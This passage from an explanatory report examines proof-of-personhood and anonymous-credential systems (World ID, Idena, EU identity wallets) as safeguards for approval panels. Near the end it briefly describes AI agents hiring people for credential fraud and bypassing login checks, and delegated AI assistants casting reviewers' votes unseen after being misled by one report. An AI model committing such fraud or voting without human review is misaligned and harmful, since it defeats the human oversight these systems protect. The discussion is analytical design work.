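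The surrounding software can fail too. The contents of Least Authority's *Worldcoin MPC Circuit Final Audit Report* list a missing check that "Allows Multiple Sign-Ups". Such a flaw might let a person get two credentials without fooling the iris matching, though the entry is not evidence that anyone exploited it.

The INSS article also warns that adversaries could acquire World IDs without the holders' knowledge. Other holders might sell or rent theirs, and the iris scan at enrolment can't prevent that.

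Matt Moynahan, chief executive of GetReal Security, compared the Zoom badge to a social network's blue tick, but for faces. According to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*, he wants companies to take "a hard look" at World before adopting it. GetReal sells deepfake detection, so it competes for the same customers, but his advice is reasonable because the system depends so heavily on one supplier's cameras.

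### Biometric data and regulators' orders

The danger of stolen biometric samples applies here too, on a much larger scale than at a single employer. World replies that it keeps very little. The Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy, and the company says it never has access to the images. In its white paper, World calls this "Personal Custody" and says it lets users control later uses of their data. This protects people against theft of their images from the company, but the split iris codes stay in the shared database because the search for duplicates requires them.

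Regulators have mostly objected to how World collected the data and on what legal basis. Proof of Talk summarised the main cases in September 2026:

- *Bavaria.* The data protection authority ordered World to delete every iris code stored since the project began, because World had relied on the wrong legal basis for processing biometric data. Spain's regulator reported the order in December 2024, and World appealed.
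- *Spain.* The regulator issued a formal warning in February 2026 after World announced plans to restart there. World said it would postpone the relaunch.
- *Kenya.* In 2025 the High Court ordered World to delete the iris and face data of more than 300,000 people within seven days. World had skipped a compulsory impact assessment and obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings.
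- *Thailand.* Regulators ordered World to stop scanning irises and delete its records, which affected about 1.2 million people, according to reports from November 2025.

Biometric Update also lists bans or enforcement in Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal and South Korea, and The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman's World* (2026) adds the Philippines.

In the German appeal, World wants the courts to decide whether its privacy technology meets the EU's legal definition of anonymisation. Anonymous data falls outside EU data protection law, so a win would remove much of the objection. World can argue that no party holds a readable iris code, but the data is meant to recognise people who come back, which is unusual for anonymous data. The question was still open in September 2026.

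Deleting iris codes also conflicts with the promise of one World ID per person. If World deletes someone's iris code but leaves their World ID valid, that person can enrol again and hold two. To prevent this, World would need to cancel the World ID when it deletes the code. Even then, the person could enrol again and get a new one, and a service that had banned the old World ID would not recognise them.

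### Who is holding the phone now

Even a perfect search shows only that a person was new on the day they enrolled, and somebody else may have the phone months later. World addresses this with Face Authentication, which compares a new selfie with the photograph from the Orb. It has also drafted a version that runs the comparison in a protected part of a cloud server, so users would have to trust that server and its provider.

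Wang and colleagues designed BioBind as a different way to connect enrolment with later use. During enrolment, someone can obtain two credentials by opening two sessions at the same moment, even if both database searches are correct. Both sessions search the same version of the database, find no match, and issue a credential. BioBind prevents this by cancelling a session if an entry has been added to the database since its search. The applicant then starts again, and the new search includes the earlier entry.

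A dishonest applicant might also have one scan searched and a different one stored, so that the next search finds nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore set four conditions for a valid enrolment:

- The scan that the system searches for, the scan it stores and the scan it links to the credential all come from one capture.
- The system really adds the new entry and leaves the old ones intact.
- The database has not changed between the search and the issue of the credential.
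- The search result is correct.

They found that the published description of World's search does not establish the first three. They did not audit the service itself, which may have safeguards that the description leaves out.

For later use, a website sends a new random challenge, as in a FIDO2 login. A trusted camera takes a fresh picture of the person's face, turns it into 512 numbers, and signs a sealed record of them together with the challenge. The person's own phone or computer then proves, without revealing either face, that

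Σ (vᵢ − v′ᵢ)² ≤ τ

where v is the list of numbers from enrolment, v′ is the fresh list, and τ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. The proof took about 2 seconds to produce, compared with 1.1 seconds for a version in which everyone simply trusts the camera to do the matching. The extra second removes the need to trust whoever compares the faces, though everyone still has to trust the camera.

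The prototype rejected all the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on the protocol. But in a full trial run with real photographs, the face matching missed a duplicate, and one person got a second credential by enrolling again with a different picture. In a separate test, 98 volunteers tried to re-enrol with changes such as glasses, new expressions or a turned head, and 1.8% of the 3,273 attempts succeeded. At that rate, someone allowed ten attempts would have up to an 18% chance of getting a second credential. Staff at the enrolment site have to limit the attempts, because the software can't count a person's attempts until it recognises that person.

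BioBind is also far from ready for use. The prototype used software in place of real cameras, and nobody has tested its defences against masks or replayed video. With real devices, an approval system could ask for a fresh capture each time someone approves a payment, which would stop a thief with a stolen phone. But a person who has rented out their credential could still look into the camera whenever the renter asked.

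## Idena: verified accounts rented out by their owners

People have rented out verified accounts on a large scale on Idena, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain together). Idena launched in August 2019 to give every person one account, one vote and an equal share of newly created coins, without using iris scans or identity documents. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of its accounts.

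### A test that everyone takes at once

Every one to three weeks, all account holders logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle, called a *flip*, showed a series of pictures in two different orders, only one of which formed a sensible story. Other participants made the flips.

The shared start time limited how many accounts one person could hold. Douceur had shown that tests of computers need a shared start time, and Ford argued in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) that tests of people do too. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates from anecdotes that an unusually quick solver could maintain two accounts, or very rarely three. The fixed hour also made it harder for some people to take part. Until 2023 it was 13:30 UTC, which is 5:30 a.m. in California in winter.

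Idena required newcomers to have an invitation code, to limit the network's growth. Newcomers also had to pass more than one round before they could vote. Idena locked 20% of each account's earnings as a "stake". Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the stake, but doing so closed the account. A person who sold a key could therefore withdraw the stake afterwards and leave the buyer with nothing. This discouraged sales, but it did little to stop an operator who had set up the account and never shown the participant the key.

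### Finding the operators

In December 2020, an operator in Russia told Idena's team about more than 500 people who would take the test for pay in local currency, or find others to do it. There were also modified versions of Idena's software that hid the private key from the people solving the puzzles, some of whom may not have known that they had an account to rent out.

The operators kept the coins that the accounts earned as rewards. From January 2020 to May 2022, the median reward was $14 per account per round, and the lowest was $1.60. Ohlhaver and colleagues put typical earnings at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, two countries where operators worked. At those rates, half an hour of a participant's time would cost $1.09 in Russia and $0.36 in Indonesia. Nobody measured what participants received. One operator filmed children in Egypt taking part, and they may have received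 nothing.

In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join a *pool* openly, with one operator running a single computer for all of them. Members did not have to give the operator their private keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues used the public transaction records to examine by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operators held the keys anyway:

- Many accounts joined or closed at the same moment, or one straight after another.
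- Members sent the operator coins they had earned before joining.
- The stakes from closed accounts went to the operator.
- The operator sent members' rewards to a currency exchange.

All 31 pools showed these signs, with minor exceptions. Payments between pools revealed that some had the same operator, so there were 23 separate controllers. In May 2022, these 23 controlled at least 40% of accounts (roughly 6,000) and about 48% of rewards. The three largest had 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

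Holding someone's key does not prove exploitation. *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022), a proposal to change Idena's rules, put the cost of renting a computer to run the software at $7 to $10 a month, and operators argued that they were providing a service. Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that a service with thousands of customers would have produced some advertising and a few complaints, and they found neither. That is weak evidence, since satisfied customers don't complain. Two operators, with about 14% of all accounts between them, admitted paying people to take the test, which is better evidence.

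Nikulin founded Idena and Berman held its coins, but their findings are unfavorable to it. The 40% figure may also be too low, because they did not examine another 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts. Their claim that no software passed the test in this period deserves more caution, because they report no separate experiment to support it.

### What the rule changes achieved

Idena first tried to warn participants by adding its web address to the puzzle screen, but this rarely worked. In one apparent exception, an operator complained of theft. Judging from the records, a participant had obtained the private key and taken the stake and the pool's rewards.

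Official pools then made renting accounts cheaper. Before pools, an operator with 500 accounts needed 500 computers, which cost at least $3,500 a month at midenaio's prices. With a pool, the operator needed only one computer. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of the network's accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

Each pool had only one vote, however many accounts it contained. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of accounts and received 70% of rewards, but had only 2.4% of the votes. Accounts outside pools had 89% of the votes. An approval system could copy this rule by counting all the accounts under one controller as a single approver.

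Rented accounts are hard to find because an operator who wanted votes more than coins could keep them outside any pool, where they would look independent. Zen (2022) warned in *IIP-3* that large pools could also release many accounts, which would instantly regain their votes and could vote together. Idena made released accounts wait three rounds before voting again.

In 2022 Idena tied part of its rewards to the size of an account's stake. midenaio (2022), in *IIP-4*, argued that larger stakes would make keys riskier to buy. An account with stake s received a share of the rewards in proportion to

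s⁰·⁹

The exponent was meant to limit the advantage of the rich, but it also favoured people with many accounts. Someone who divides the same money equally among k accounts earns about k⁰·¹ times as much as with one account, or 58% more with 100 accounts. midenaio acknowledged that pools would gain by spreading their money across accounts, and considered this an improvement in security.

In July 2022, a second change applied the same formula to the rewards for running the network. midenaio's model predicted that people running their own computers would receive 22% of these rewards, up from 5.5%, with most of the gain going to those with large stakes. The average reward for the three richest would rise from 49 coins to 3,655, while the average for the group with the smallest stakes would fall from 46 to 44. Idena had given up equal rewards to make renting less profitable.

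One of the three largest networks of pools disappeared after this change. An Indonesian operator's pool, which once had more than 1,400 accounts, closed after later changes that were expected to reduce the rewards of pools without stakes (Idena's *IIP-7*). The falling price of Idena's coin may have contributed, since the whole network had already shrunk from 15,778 accounts in April 2022 to about 11,000 by July. People also found new ways to exploit the rewards. In *IIP-12*, midenaio (2023) described participants who verified an account, collected the bonus for accepting an invitation, closed the account and looked for another invitation. Passport, a service that collects evidence that its users are human, stopped accepting Idena accounts in January 2026 (Passport's *Idena Stamp (Retired)*).

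### Who decides how an account is used

Idena's participants were mostly real and distinct people, but those behind the rented accounts were not independent, and many were probably not informed. The test showed that a person was present for two minutes, and whoever held the key controlled the account for the rest of the fortnight.

Testing people more often does not prevent renting. A buyer who has lost touch with the seller will fail the next test, but a paid participant comes back for every round. Ohlhaver and colleagues observe that renting spread in Idena after the stakes had discouraged sales. They also cite an allegation that World IDs once sold for about $30, and warn that stopping such sales could lead to renting there too.

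*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes measuring such systems by what an attacker pays for each additional verified key. Suppose an online community is voting on whether to give someone $1 million, with 1,100 honest members against and 900 in favour. The recipient needs 201 more votes. If accounts rent for $14 each, the median reward on Idena, the recipient can win for $2,814. With m accounts at a rent of r each, buying a decision worth V is profitable whenever

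m × r < V

This attack would be unprofitable only if the rent exceeded about $4,975 per account. But the rent depends on what account holders can earn elsewhere, and it doesn't necessarily rise with the value of the decision. At $14 an account, a vote this close is safe only for decisions worth less than about $2,800.

Now suppose the same $1 million payment needs approval from three of five known employees. The thief could offer each of three approvers more than $330,000 and still make a profit. The panel is still much less exposed to renting, although bribery among colleagues does happen. The thief can approach only five people, each of whom risks losing their job and perhaps their freedom, and any of them may report the offer. In the online vote, the recipient can advertise to thousands of strangers and loses nothing when one refuses. The organisation can also ask an employee to explain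 an approval afterwards, which is impossible in a secret ballot.

A panel of remote contractors who have never met their employer falls somewhere between the two, as the cheaply rented identities in the North Korean schemes suggest.

### Locking a key so that its use can be sold

Someone who buys a vote normally has to trust the seller to cast it as agreed. A secure *enclave* can remove that need, because it is a protected part of a processor that runs a program even the computer's owner cannot alter. If the program creates a private key inside the enclave and never reveals it, only the program can sign with that key. A voter could set the program to sign ballots only for one candidate and sell that guarantee to a buyer, while still using the key for everything else.

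Researchers call this *key encumbrance*. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), a study of organisations whose members vote through a blockchain, came with working code for it. The researchers judged the immediate danger limited because a few large holders already dominated most such votes. An encumbered key would be harder to detect than Idena's rented accounts, whose operators made little effort to hide their payments.

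The main proposed defence is a *proof of complete knowledge*, which shows that somebody has, or could have had, the whole key outside any such lock. A seller who has seen the key could have kept a copy, so they cannot promise a buyer exclusive control. According to *Liquefaction* (2024), a key needs only one such proof, because nobody can later show that every copy is gone. In 2023, producing these proofs on ordinary phones was not yet practical.

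The proof doesn't show that only one person holds the key, or that the holder is the right person. Idena's operators could have passed, since they had the keys. The proof also conflicts with the advice for staff approvals, because an open vote may need keys that voters can extract, while a company is better off with hardware keys that its approvers cannot copy.

Some voting systems also prevent voters from proving how they voted, so a buyer can't check. One tool for this is a proof that convinces only its intended recipient, because everyone else knows the recipient could have forged it. Enclaves can undermine this too, by locking away the recipient's forging key so that it can't be used to forge anything. The proof will then convince other people as well. *Liquefaction* therefore recommends first asking the recipient for a proof of complete knowledge.

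None of this does much to protect a person under threat, who can prove that they have the key and then sign whatever they are told to. Letting people cancel a credential and get a new one helps more, because a victim can do it once the threat has passed. It also gives buyers less reason to trust a willing seller, who could cancel the credential after selling it.

### Whether AI can pass a timed test

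Idena's designers relied on flips being too hard for software to solve. Ford warned in 2020 that this might not last, and in August 2022 Idena began adding noise to the pictures to hinder AI. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites research on similar puzzles. One program solved every challenge in Google's reCAPTCHA v2 in no more attempts than a person needs, and another was more accurate than people on most tests of visual reasoning. AI agents still failed some tests that required realistic interaction with a web page, but an adaptive program can overcome a new defence within months.

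Designers should therefore assume that current models can solve flips. The two-minute limit offers little protection, because software can work on all six at once.

*Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, January 2026) proposes that websites keep giving each account new tasks that must be completed within seconds. It reports tests of four kinds of task on 30 people and several unnamed AI models that can interpret images.

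| Task | People who succeeded in time | AI attempts that succeeded in time |
|---|---|---|
| Matching distorted pictures | 92% | 12% |
| Short reasoning problems | 85% | 18% |
| Responding with speech or movement | 100% | About 0% |
| Following moving objects | 95% | About 0% |

The gap between people and the AI is large, but much of it may reflect how the researchers connected the models. The AI took 18 seconds on average to match pictures, against six for people, and many of its answers were simply late. Faster models would remove people's speed advantage. In one version of the third task, the user reads a random phrase aloud, which voice-cloning software can also do. Maleki and colleagues call the results illustrative and recommend changing the tasks as AI improves. They also want alternatives for people with visual, hearing or motor impairments, though an attacker could choose whichever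 alternative is easiest to automate.

Even if no AI could pass the test, an attacker could hire people to take it. Maleki and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the cost rises in proportion to the number of accounts. That cost can be very low. If each task takes 15 seconds and workers can do them one after another, keeping 201 accounts active for one round takes about 50 minutes of work, or less than $2 at the Russian rate. If everyone has to take the test at once, as on Idena, the attacker needs 201 people for half an hour each. Control of a $1 million decision would then cost about $219.

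## Personhood credentials and the European identity wallet

Idena tried to count people without relying on any authority, and a few operators ended up controlling many of its accounts. Governments already keep registers of their residents and could count people more reliably, but few users would want a government to see every website they visit. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a way for an authority to vouch for people without learning what they do afterwards. The European Union's planned digital identity wallets could supply such credentials. The credentials would suit anonymous reviewers who vote on a decision, because the system could catch anyone who votes twice. But they would also hide whether the reviewers all worked for one company.

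### One credential from each issuer

An issuer has to check whether an applicant has enrolled before, so that each person gets at most one credential. Credentials must also expire or need regular renewal, which limits how long a stolen or borrowed one stays useful.

Each website receives a different pseudonym for the same person, and the websites and the issuer cannot link them even if they pool their records. A website can determine only that a visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that nobody has used this credential there before.

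Adler and colleagues relied on AI being unable to appear in person or break the best cryptography. Enrolment therefore depends on something that happened offline, though not necessarily an iris scan. A passport would be enough, because its holder had to complete some steps in person to get it.

Someone who enrols with a government, a university and a charity can hold three credentials, because each issuer checks only its own list. Adler and colleagues intended this. A single issuer could impose its terms on everyone or shut a critic out of much of the internet, and unlimited credentials would not limit fake accounts. With several issuers, people have a choice but can still get only a handful of credentials each.

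A person with several credentials can do more harm in a small group than in a large one. Three accounts give someone little extra influence on a forum with a million users, but on a panel where three of five reviewers must approve, a person with three credentials can fill three seats and approve alone. A panel should therefore require every reviewer to use the same issuer, even though this removes the choice of issuer that Adler and colleagues wanted to protect.

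### How a repeated number exposes a double vote

A typical anonymous credential works in four steps:

1. At enrolment, the person's phone creates a secret number. The issuer checks that the person is new and signs the secret without seeing it.
2. To vote, the phone combines the secret with the name of the decision to produce a pseudonym.
3. The phone sends the vote and the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer signed.
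4. The voting system checks the proof and looks for the same pseudonym among the earlier votes.

The pseudonym does the same job as World ID's nullifier. One way to compute it is to raise a number c, which stands for the decision, to the power of the secret s, and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. With the prime 23,

pseudonym = remainder of cˢ ÷ 23

Suppose five reviewers have the secrets 3, 7, 9, 14 and 16, and that c is 5 for the decision to release a new AI model. The reviewer with the secret 3 gets the pseudonym 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. Releasing the model takes three votes, and the system receives these five ballots:

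| Ballot | Pseudonym | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Approve |
| 2 | 17 | Approve |
| 3 | 11 | Reject |
| 4 | 13 | Reject |
| 5 | 17 | Approve |

The pseudonym 17 appears twice, so the reviewer with the secret 7 has voted twice. A system that only counted ballots would release the model by three votes to two. Without the extra ballot, the vote is tied at two each, and the reviewer with the secret 16, whose pseudonym would be 3, has not voted yet.

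For the next decision, c might be 7, and the same double voter would appear as 5 instead of 17. Real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long, so nobody can recover the secret from a pseudonym or link the two pseudonyms. The organisation can therefore discard the extra ballot but cannot discipline whoever cast it.

As with World ID, the organisation still has to check each reviewer's identity before the first vote, enrol their credential, and make sure no credential fills two seats. Each ballot's proof can then show that the voter is one of the five reviewers without showing which one.

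The secret also has to be hard to guess. If phones used national identity numbers as the secret, anyone with a list of residents could compute everyone's pseudonym and look for matches. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) uses a function that several servers compute together, so that no single server holds the whole key.

### Adding people who vouch for each other

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) try to give such systems a rigorous foundation by combining two kinds of credential. A trusted authority issues a personhood credential, which confirms that someone is unique and can include attributes such as age or institutional affiliation. People issue *verifiable relationship credentials* to one another to record reputation and real-world dealings.

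The framework defines security through *ideal functionalities*. An ideal functionality describes what would happen if a perfectly honest party did the whole job, for example by collecting five sealed votes and announcing only the total. Cryptographers then try to prove that an attacker can achieve nothing against the real protocol that would be impossible against this imaginary party. Choudhuri and colleagues apply the method to three main properties, which in the example of the five reviewers amount to the following:

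- *Sybil resistance*: a reviewer cannot get a second vote by inventing another participant.
- *Authenticated personhood*: a program cannot produce an acceptable proof unless it has a credential that an authority issued to a person.
- *Unlinkability across contexts*: nobody can tell that 17 in one vote and 5 in the next belong to the same reviewer.

They also constructed protocols that achieve these properties. A proof of this kind is valuable because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it assumes the authority is honest at enrolment.

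Relationship credentials could help people establish their reputation. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph*, Garg and Montgomery give the example of a cryptographer who wants to prove that many colleagues endorse her work without revealing which ones. Developers can build both kinds of credentials with *zkbk*, an open-source library from LF Decentralized Trust.

In Douceur's analysis, a group of attackers could vouch for any number of invented newcomers. If everyone who vouches also needs a personhood credential, the attackers can no longer invent newcomers. This rule would have made it harder to run the accounts that pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils to share control. It might not have stopped Jia Tan, who did two years of useful work and could have earned endorsements from people who suspected nothing.

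### The European wallet at the end of 2026

A 2024 regulation requires every EU member state to offer a digital identity wallet, free to individuals. The wallet is a phone app that can hold documents such as an identity card or driving licence. Its core is a signed record called *person identification data* (PID), which must be unique within the member state. A European Commission discussion paper, which Porcelli cites, accepts that having a PID would be enough to indicate that a user is human, provided that a limit prevents re-use.

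A website can already ask a wallet to prove that it holds person identification data (PID) without requesting a name or date of birth. But the wallet still shows the signed record, which two websites could recognise and compare. From 24 December 2026, any organisation that asks a wallet for information must also register. Registering every website that wants to count its visitors would be impractical.

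Member states were supposed to offer wallets by the same date. By mid-September, only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Romania launched its ROWallet around that time (Liang, *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, 2026). In early December, Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still developing the certification requirements, and Latvia expected its own wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Ozols may not have counted apps that were in use but not yet certified.

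The Council of the EU was more positive in a 2026 progress document. It assessed 42 recommendations on digital policy and found significant progress only on the wallet. But Euractiv reported that the Commission and national experts were still arguing over important technical details as the deadline approached. An organisation choosing a system for its reviewers in December 2026 could not yet rely on wallets in most member states.

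### One issuer and a stock of tokens

Porcelli has designed a system called the Clear Human Web, in which only one organisation, the issuer, interacts with the wallet. The issuer gives each person a stock of tokens, and the person's browser spends one at each website. The only information the website receives about the visitor is that somebody with a PID vouches for them.

The issuer must sign the tokens without seeing them, or it could recognise them later and work out who had visited which site. It uses a *blind signature*, which David Chaum invented in the early 1980s for electronic payments. A toy version, in which every result is a remainder after division by 33, works like this:

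1. The browser picks a random value for the token, say 5, and a disguise, say 2. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The issuer signs by raising what it received to the power of its private key, also 7 in this example. 7⁷ leaves 28.
3. The browser removes the disguise by dividing by 2 and gets the signature 14.
4. A website checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which is 3. 14³ leaves 5, the value of the token, so the signature is valid.

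The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the website sees only 5 and 14. With numbers of realistic size, the two could not match their records even if they cooperated. They might still notice that somebody collected tokens a few seconds before a visit, so browsers collect tokens in advance.

Porcelli defines the Clear Human Web by five properties. The present version achieves them with some gaps:

| Property | What it means | Main gap today |
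|---|---|---|
| Admission by persons | A person with a PID vouches for every visitor and every publisher | A dishonest issuer could sign tokens for machines |
| No identity | Nobody learns from the system who reads or publishes what | A state that runs the issuer learns who collects tokens |
| Unlinkability | Nobody can connect two visits by the same person | Network addresses can connect them unless the visitor hides the address |
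| Bounded multiplicity | A person can appear as at most k visitors on one site in a set period | A person can get more tokens under a new pseudonym |
| Delegation tolerance | A program may act within its owner's share of tokens | A website cannot tell the program from its owner |

The k in the table is the number of tokens per period, not the number of approvals in a k-of-n rule. If a website accepts several issuers, the limit on the number of visitors N that one person can appear as is

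N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … 

with one term for each issuer. A website that accepts one issuer with 20 tokens per person and another with 30 could see the same person as 50 visitors. This is the cost of having several issuers again, now in a system where each of them hands out many tokens.

The limit holds only if every issuer is honest and each person has one pseudonym per issuer. Current wallet specifications don't meet the second condition because they let people delete a pseudonym and create another. Someone who does this twice can collect 60 tokens from the issuer that allows 20. A person may also have several wallets, each with its own pseudonyms.

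These tokens are unsuitable for a panel's votes. The issuer has to set k well above one because people visit many websites, but a reviewer with 20 tokens could vote 20 times. Porcelli acknowledges that votes instead need a pseudonym that stays the same for each person on each site.

### What the wallets would need

Three changes to the wallets would lead to that tool, and websites would not have to alter their own software for any of them:

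- *One pseudonym per person at each issuer.* The wallet's technical framework keeps this as a requirement, but the current design does not support it. The limit of k would then apply to people instead of pseudonyms.
- *A zero-knowledge proof of holding a PID.* The issuer would no longer see the signed record. A phone can produce such a proof in under a second, but the published method reveals at least one personal detail, and the EU's reference app does not switch the feature on.
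- *A pseudonym inside that proof.* The wallet would compute it from the PID, the website and the period. Each person would then count once per site (k = 1), and nobody would need tokens or an issuer to sign them.

Porcelli would also have browsers connect through Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses. Eagen, Ngo and colleagues (2026) work on the same problem in *OpenAC*, which describes an anonymous credential and explains how it would meet the wallet's legal and technical requirements.

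With all three changes, the wallet could support the vote in the example, but a PID is unique only within one member state. Someone who managed to hold PIDs from two countries would have two pseudonyms, so a panel with members from several countries would still need to compare names at appointment.

### When a program uses the credential

Porcelli deliberately lets people give their tokens to a program, such as an assistant that collects news articles. The program can use no more than its owner's share. This is harmless when the aim is to limit traffic, but it is a serious gap in an approval rule, because a valid token shows only that a person allowed a program to act, and that person may never have seen the decision.

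Adler and colleagues see delegation as a benefit if people declare it. An AI agent could use its owner's credential to show that it acts for a real person, without naming them. If the agent caused harm, a service could suspend the owner's credential so the owner could not return with a new agent. They also point out that a credential can reveal when several agents have the same owner. An approval system could use this to count one reviewer's three assistants as one approver.

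The credential cannot reveal that five different reviewers have all delegated their votes to similar AI assistants. If the assistants all run on the same model and are deceived by the same misleading safety report, the system receives five valid votes under five different pseudonyms, although no human has examined the evidence.

A service can forbid delegation, but Adler and colleagues expect the ban to be hard to enforce. They suggest looking for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. That might work on a dating site, but a reviewer who votes once a month leaves too little activity to analyse. Requiring a fingerprint or a touch for each vote would make a person take part, but that person might only accept what the assistant has drafted.

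People may also act for an AI agent in exchange for money. Porcelli cites research by Mehta on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud and bypassing login checks, at a median price of $25. An organisation could ask its reviewers to explain a vote in conversation, to test whether they made the decision themselves, but that would end their anonymity.

### Anonymous reviewers may share an employer

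Reviewers may need anonymity because the people they displease can retaliate. An engineer who votes against releasing a profitable model may lose a promotion, and the next reviewer will remember it. A secret vote protects both reviewers. It also makes bribery less attractive, as long as a briber cannot check how anyone voted.

Anonymity gives limited protection in a small group, even when the cryptography works. If a panel of five votes unanimously, everyone knows how everyone voted. If the vote is four to one, each person in the majority knows that the dissenter is one of the other four, and may guess which. The organisation could announce only whether the proposal passed, but if all five must approve, announcing that it passed would still reveal every vote.

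To judge whether reviewers are independent, somebody has to know whom they work for, whom they are related to and who pays them. A log of five unlinkable pseudonyms would correctly show that a panel has five different members, but it would conceal all of this. The members could be two colleagues, their manager, the manager's husband and a consultant whose only client is the company under review.

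The attributes in Choudhuri and colleagues' framework partly solve this, since each reviewer could prove an affiliation without giving a name. This protects anonymity best in large groups. If an organisation picks reviewers from a pool of 20 people, five from each of four employers, revealing a reviewer's employer narrows the possibilities to five people. Also revealing the reviewer's profession might leave only one.

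A system could go further and hide the employer as well. In the same way as it computes a pseudonym for each person, it could compute a tag for each employer:

tag = F(employer, decision)

Two reviewers from one company would produce the same tag, and the system would reject the second reviewer without being given the company's name. An outsider could try every employer to find which one matches a tag, so the function that produces the tags would need a secret key split among several servers, as in the system of Vozda and colleagues.

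Reviewers control which credentials they present. A reviewer with two jobs could show only the one that poses no conflict of interest, and a credential from one employer does not prove that there is no other. Authorities rarely issue credentials about friendships, and no one issues them about bribes. Relationship credentials have the same limitation, because two reviewers who want to look like strangers can decline to vouch for each other.

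Separating the independence check from the vote is more practical. A conflicts officer learns the candidates' names, asks about their jobs, families and income, and decides who may serve. The reviewers then vote under pseudonyms that the officer cannot connect to those names. The officer could still fill the panel with friends, so a second person should review the appointments. The independence check would not catch a reviewer who takes a bribe after being appointed.

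The choice of context for the pseudonyms affects what an auditor can find later. An auditor can check whether two reviewers always vote together if each keeps the same pseudonym for a year, but not if they get a new one for every decision. Two reviewers who each approve half of all proposals, independently of each other, would agree on ten decisions in a row only about once in 1,000 times (0.5¹⁰). Honest reviewers agree more often than that because they look at the same evidence, so a long run of agreement justifies asking questions but not making an accusation. However, a year of votes under one pseudonym may reveal who the reviewer is, for instance if the votes stop during somebody's parental leave.

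For most company decisions, named reviewers with protection against dismissal are probably better than anonymous ones, because the organisation can check their connections and ask for their reasons. Anonymity makes more sense when the people under review have power over the reviewers' careers or safety and nobody can stop them from using it.

### State power and exclusion

Many people could not get a credential based on a government document. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and that 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for online transactions. The Clear Human Web would also exclude residents of countries outside the EU and anyone without a suitable phone. A company can lend its reviewers phones but cannot give them PIDs, so a panel that required the European wallet could not appoint an expert who lives in Kenya.

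Adler and colleagues reply that credentials should be optional where possible, and that other issuers could serve people whom governments have missed. They acknowledge that an optional credential can still become necessary in practice if readers start dismissing anyone who lacks one. Tobin South, who co-wrote the proposal, told MIT News in *3 Questions* that going to a particular place in person to prove you are human could be frightening in some political environments.

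Digital rights groups warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track and that its safeguards are not ready, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). In the study presented in *Verifying Humanness* (Sharma, 2025), participants favoured government issuers for government services, but some did not want a government credential for social media.

A deeper objection is that the state decides who counts as a person online. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* argues that identity systems are open to exclusion, loss, theft and coercion, and that the right to take part should not depend on them. Under Porcelli's design, someone whose PID is revoked by the state can't collect new tokens and can use their existing ones only until the end of the period. Zero-knowledge proofs would hide what people do with their credentials, but would not stop the state from revoking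 those credentials.

The usual reply is to have several issuers. This works well for public forums, because someone whom the government has cut off can turn to another issuer. A small panel cannot do this as easily, because a member could use credentials from different issuers to get extra votes. It could still accept other credentials if a conflicts officer who knows the members' names checks that nobody has two seats.

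Adler and colleagues warn that a dishonest issuer could also create fraudulent credentials for its own use, and neither blind signatures nor zero-knowledge proofs would reveal them. A panel that reviews a government's own AI systems should therefore get its credentials from a different issuer, because that government could use the wallet to remove a critical reviewer or add reviewers who don't exist.

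## Two-person control, collusion and shared judgement

If reviewers are anonymous, an auditor may never learn that two of them work for the same company. For nuclear weapons, the US military instead investigates both members of a pair, keeps evaluating them, and has them work in the same place. Missile officers have still covered for each other, and some laboratory experiments suggest that two people can be easier to bribe than one. A newer problem is that even two honest reviewers may rely on the same AI model, so their judgements may not be independent.

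### Two people who can each recognise a wrong act

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task, so a clerk who could confirm only that a technician was in the room would not qualify.

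Most approval rules require less of the second person. Bybit's executives signed a transaction whose code they probably couldn't interpret, so they would not have qualified as a team under this standard. The second person at a nuclear site also watches the work itself, which is safer than approving a description of it on a screen.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gave detailed instructions for applying the principle. Units had to identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Team members had to be trained, certified as reliable and assigned to the particular task. Anyone who noticed a wrong act had to immediately try to stop it, and then report it.

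A violation occurred as soon as a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touched nothing. But the Air Force let a member of a larger team use a lavatory inside the zone if it gave no access to the weapon and the others knew where their colleague was. An unqualified visitor needed two qualified escorts. The guard at the entrance could not count as the second member of a team inside.

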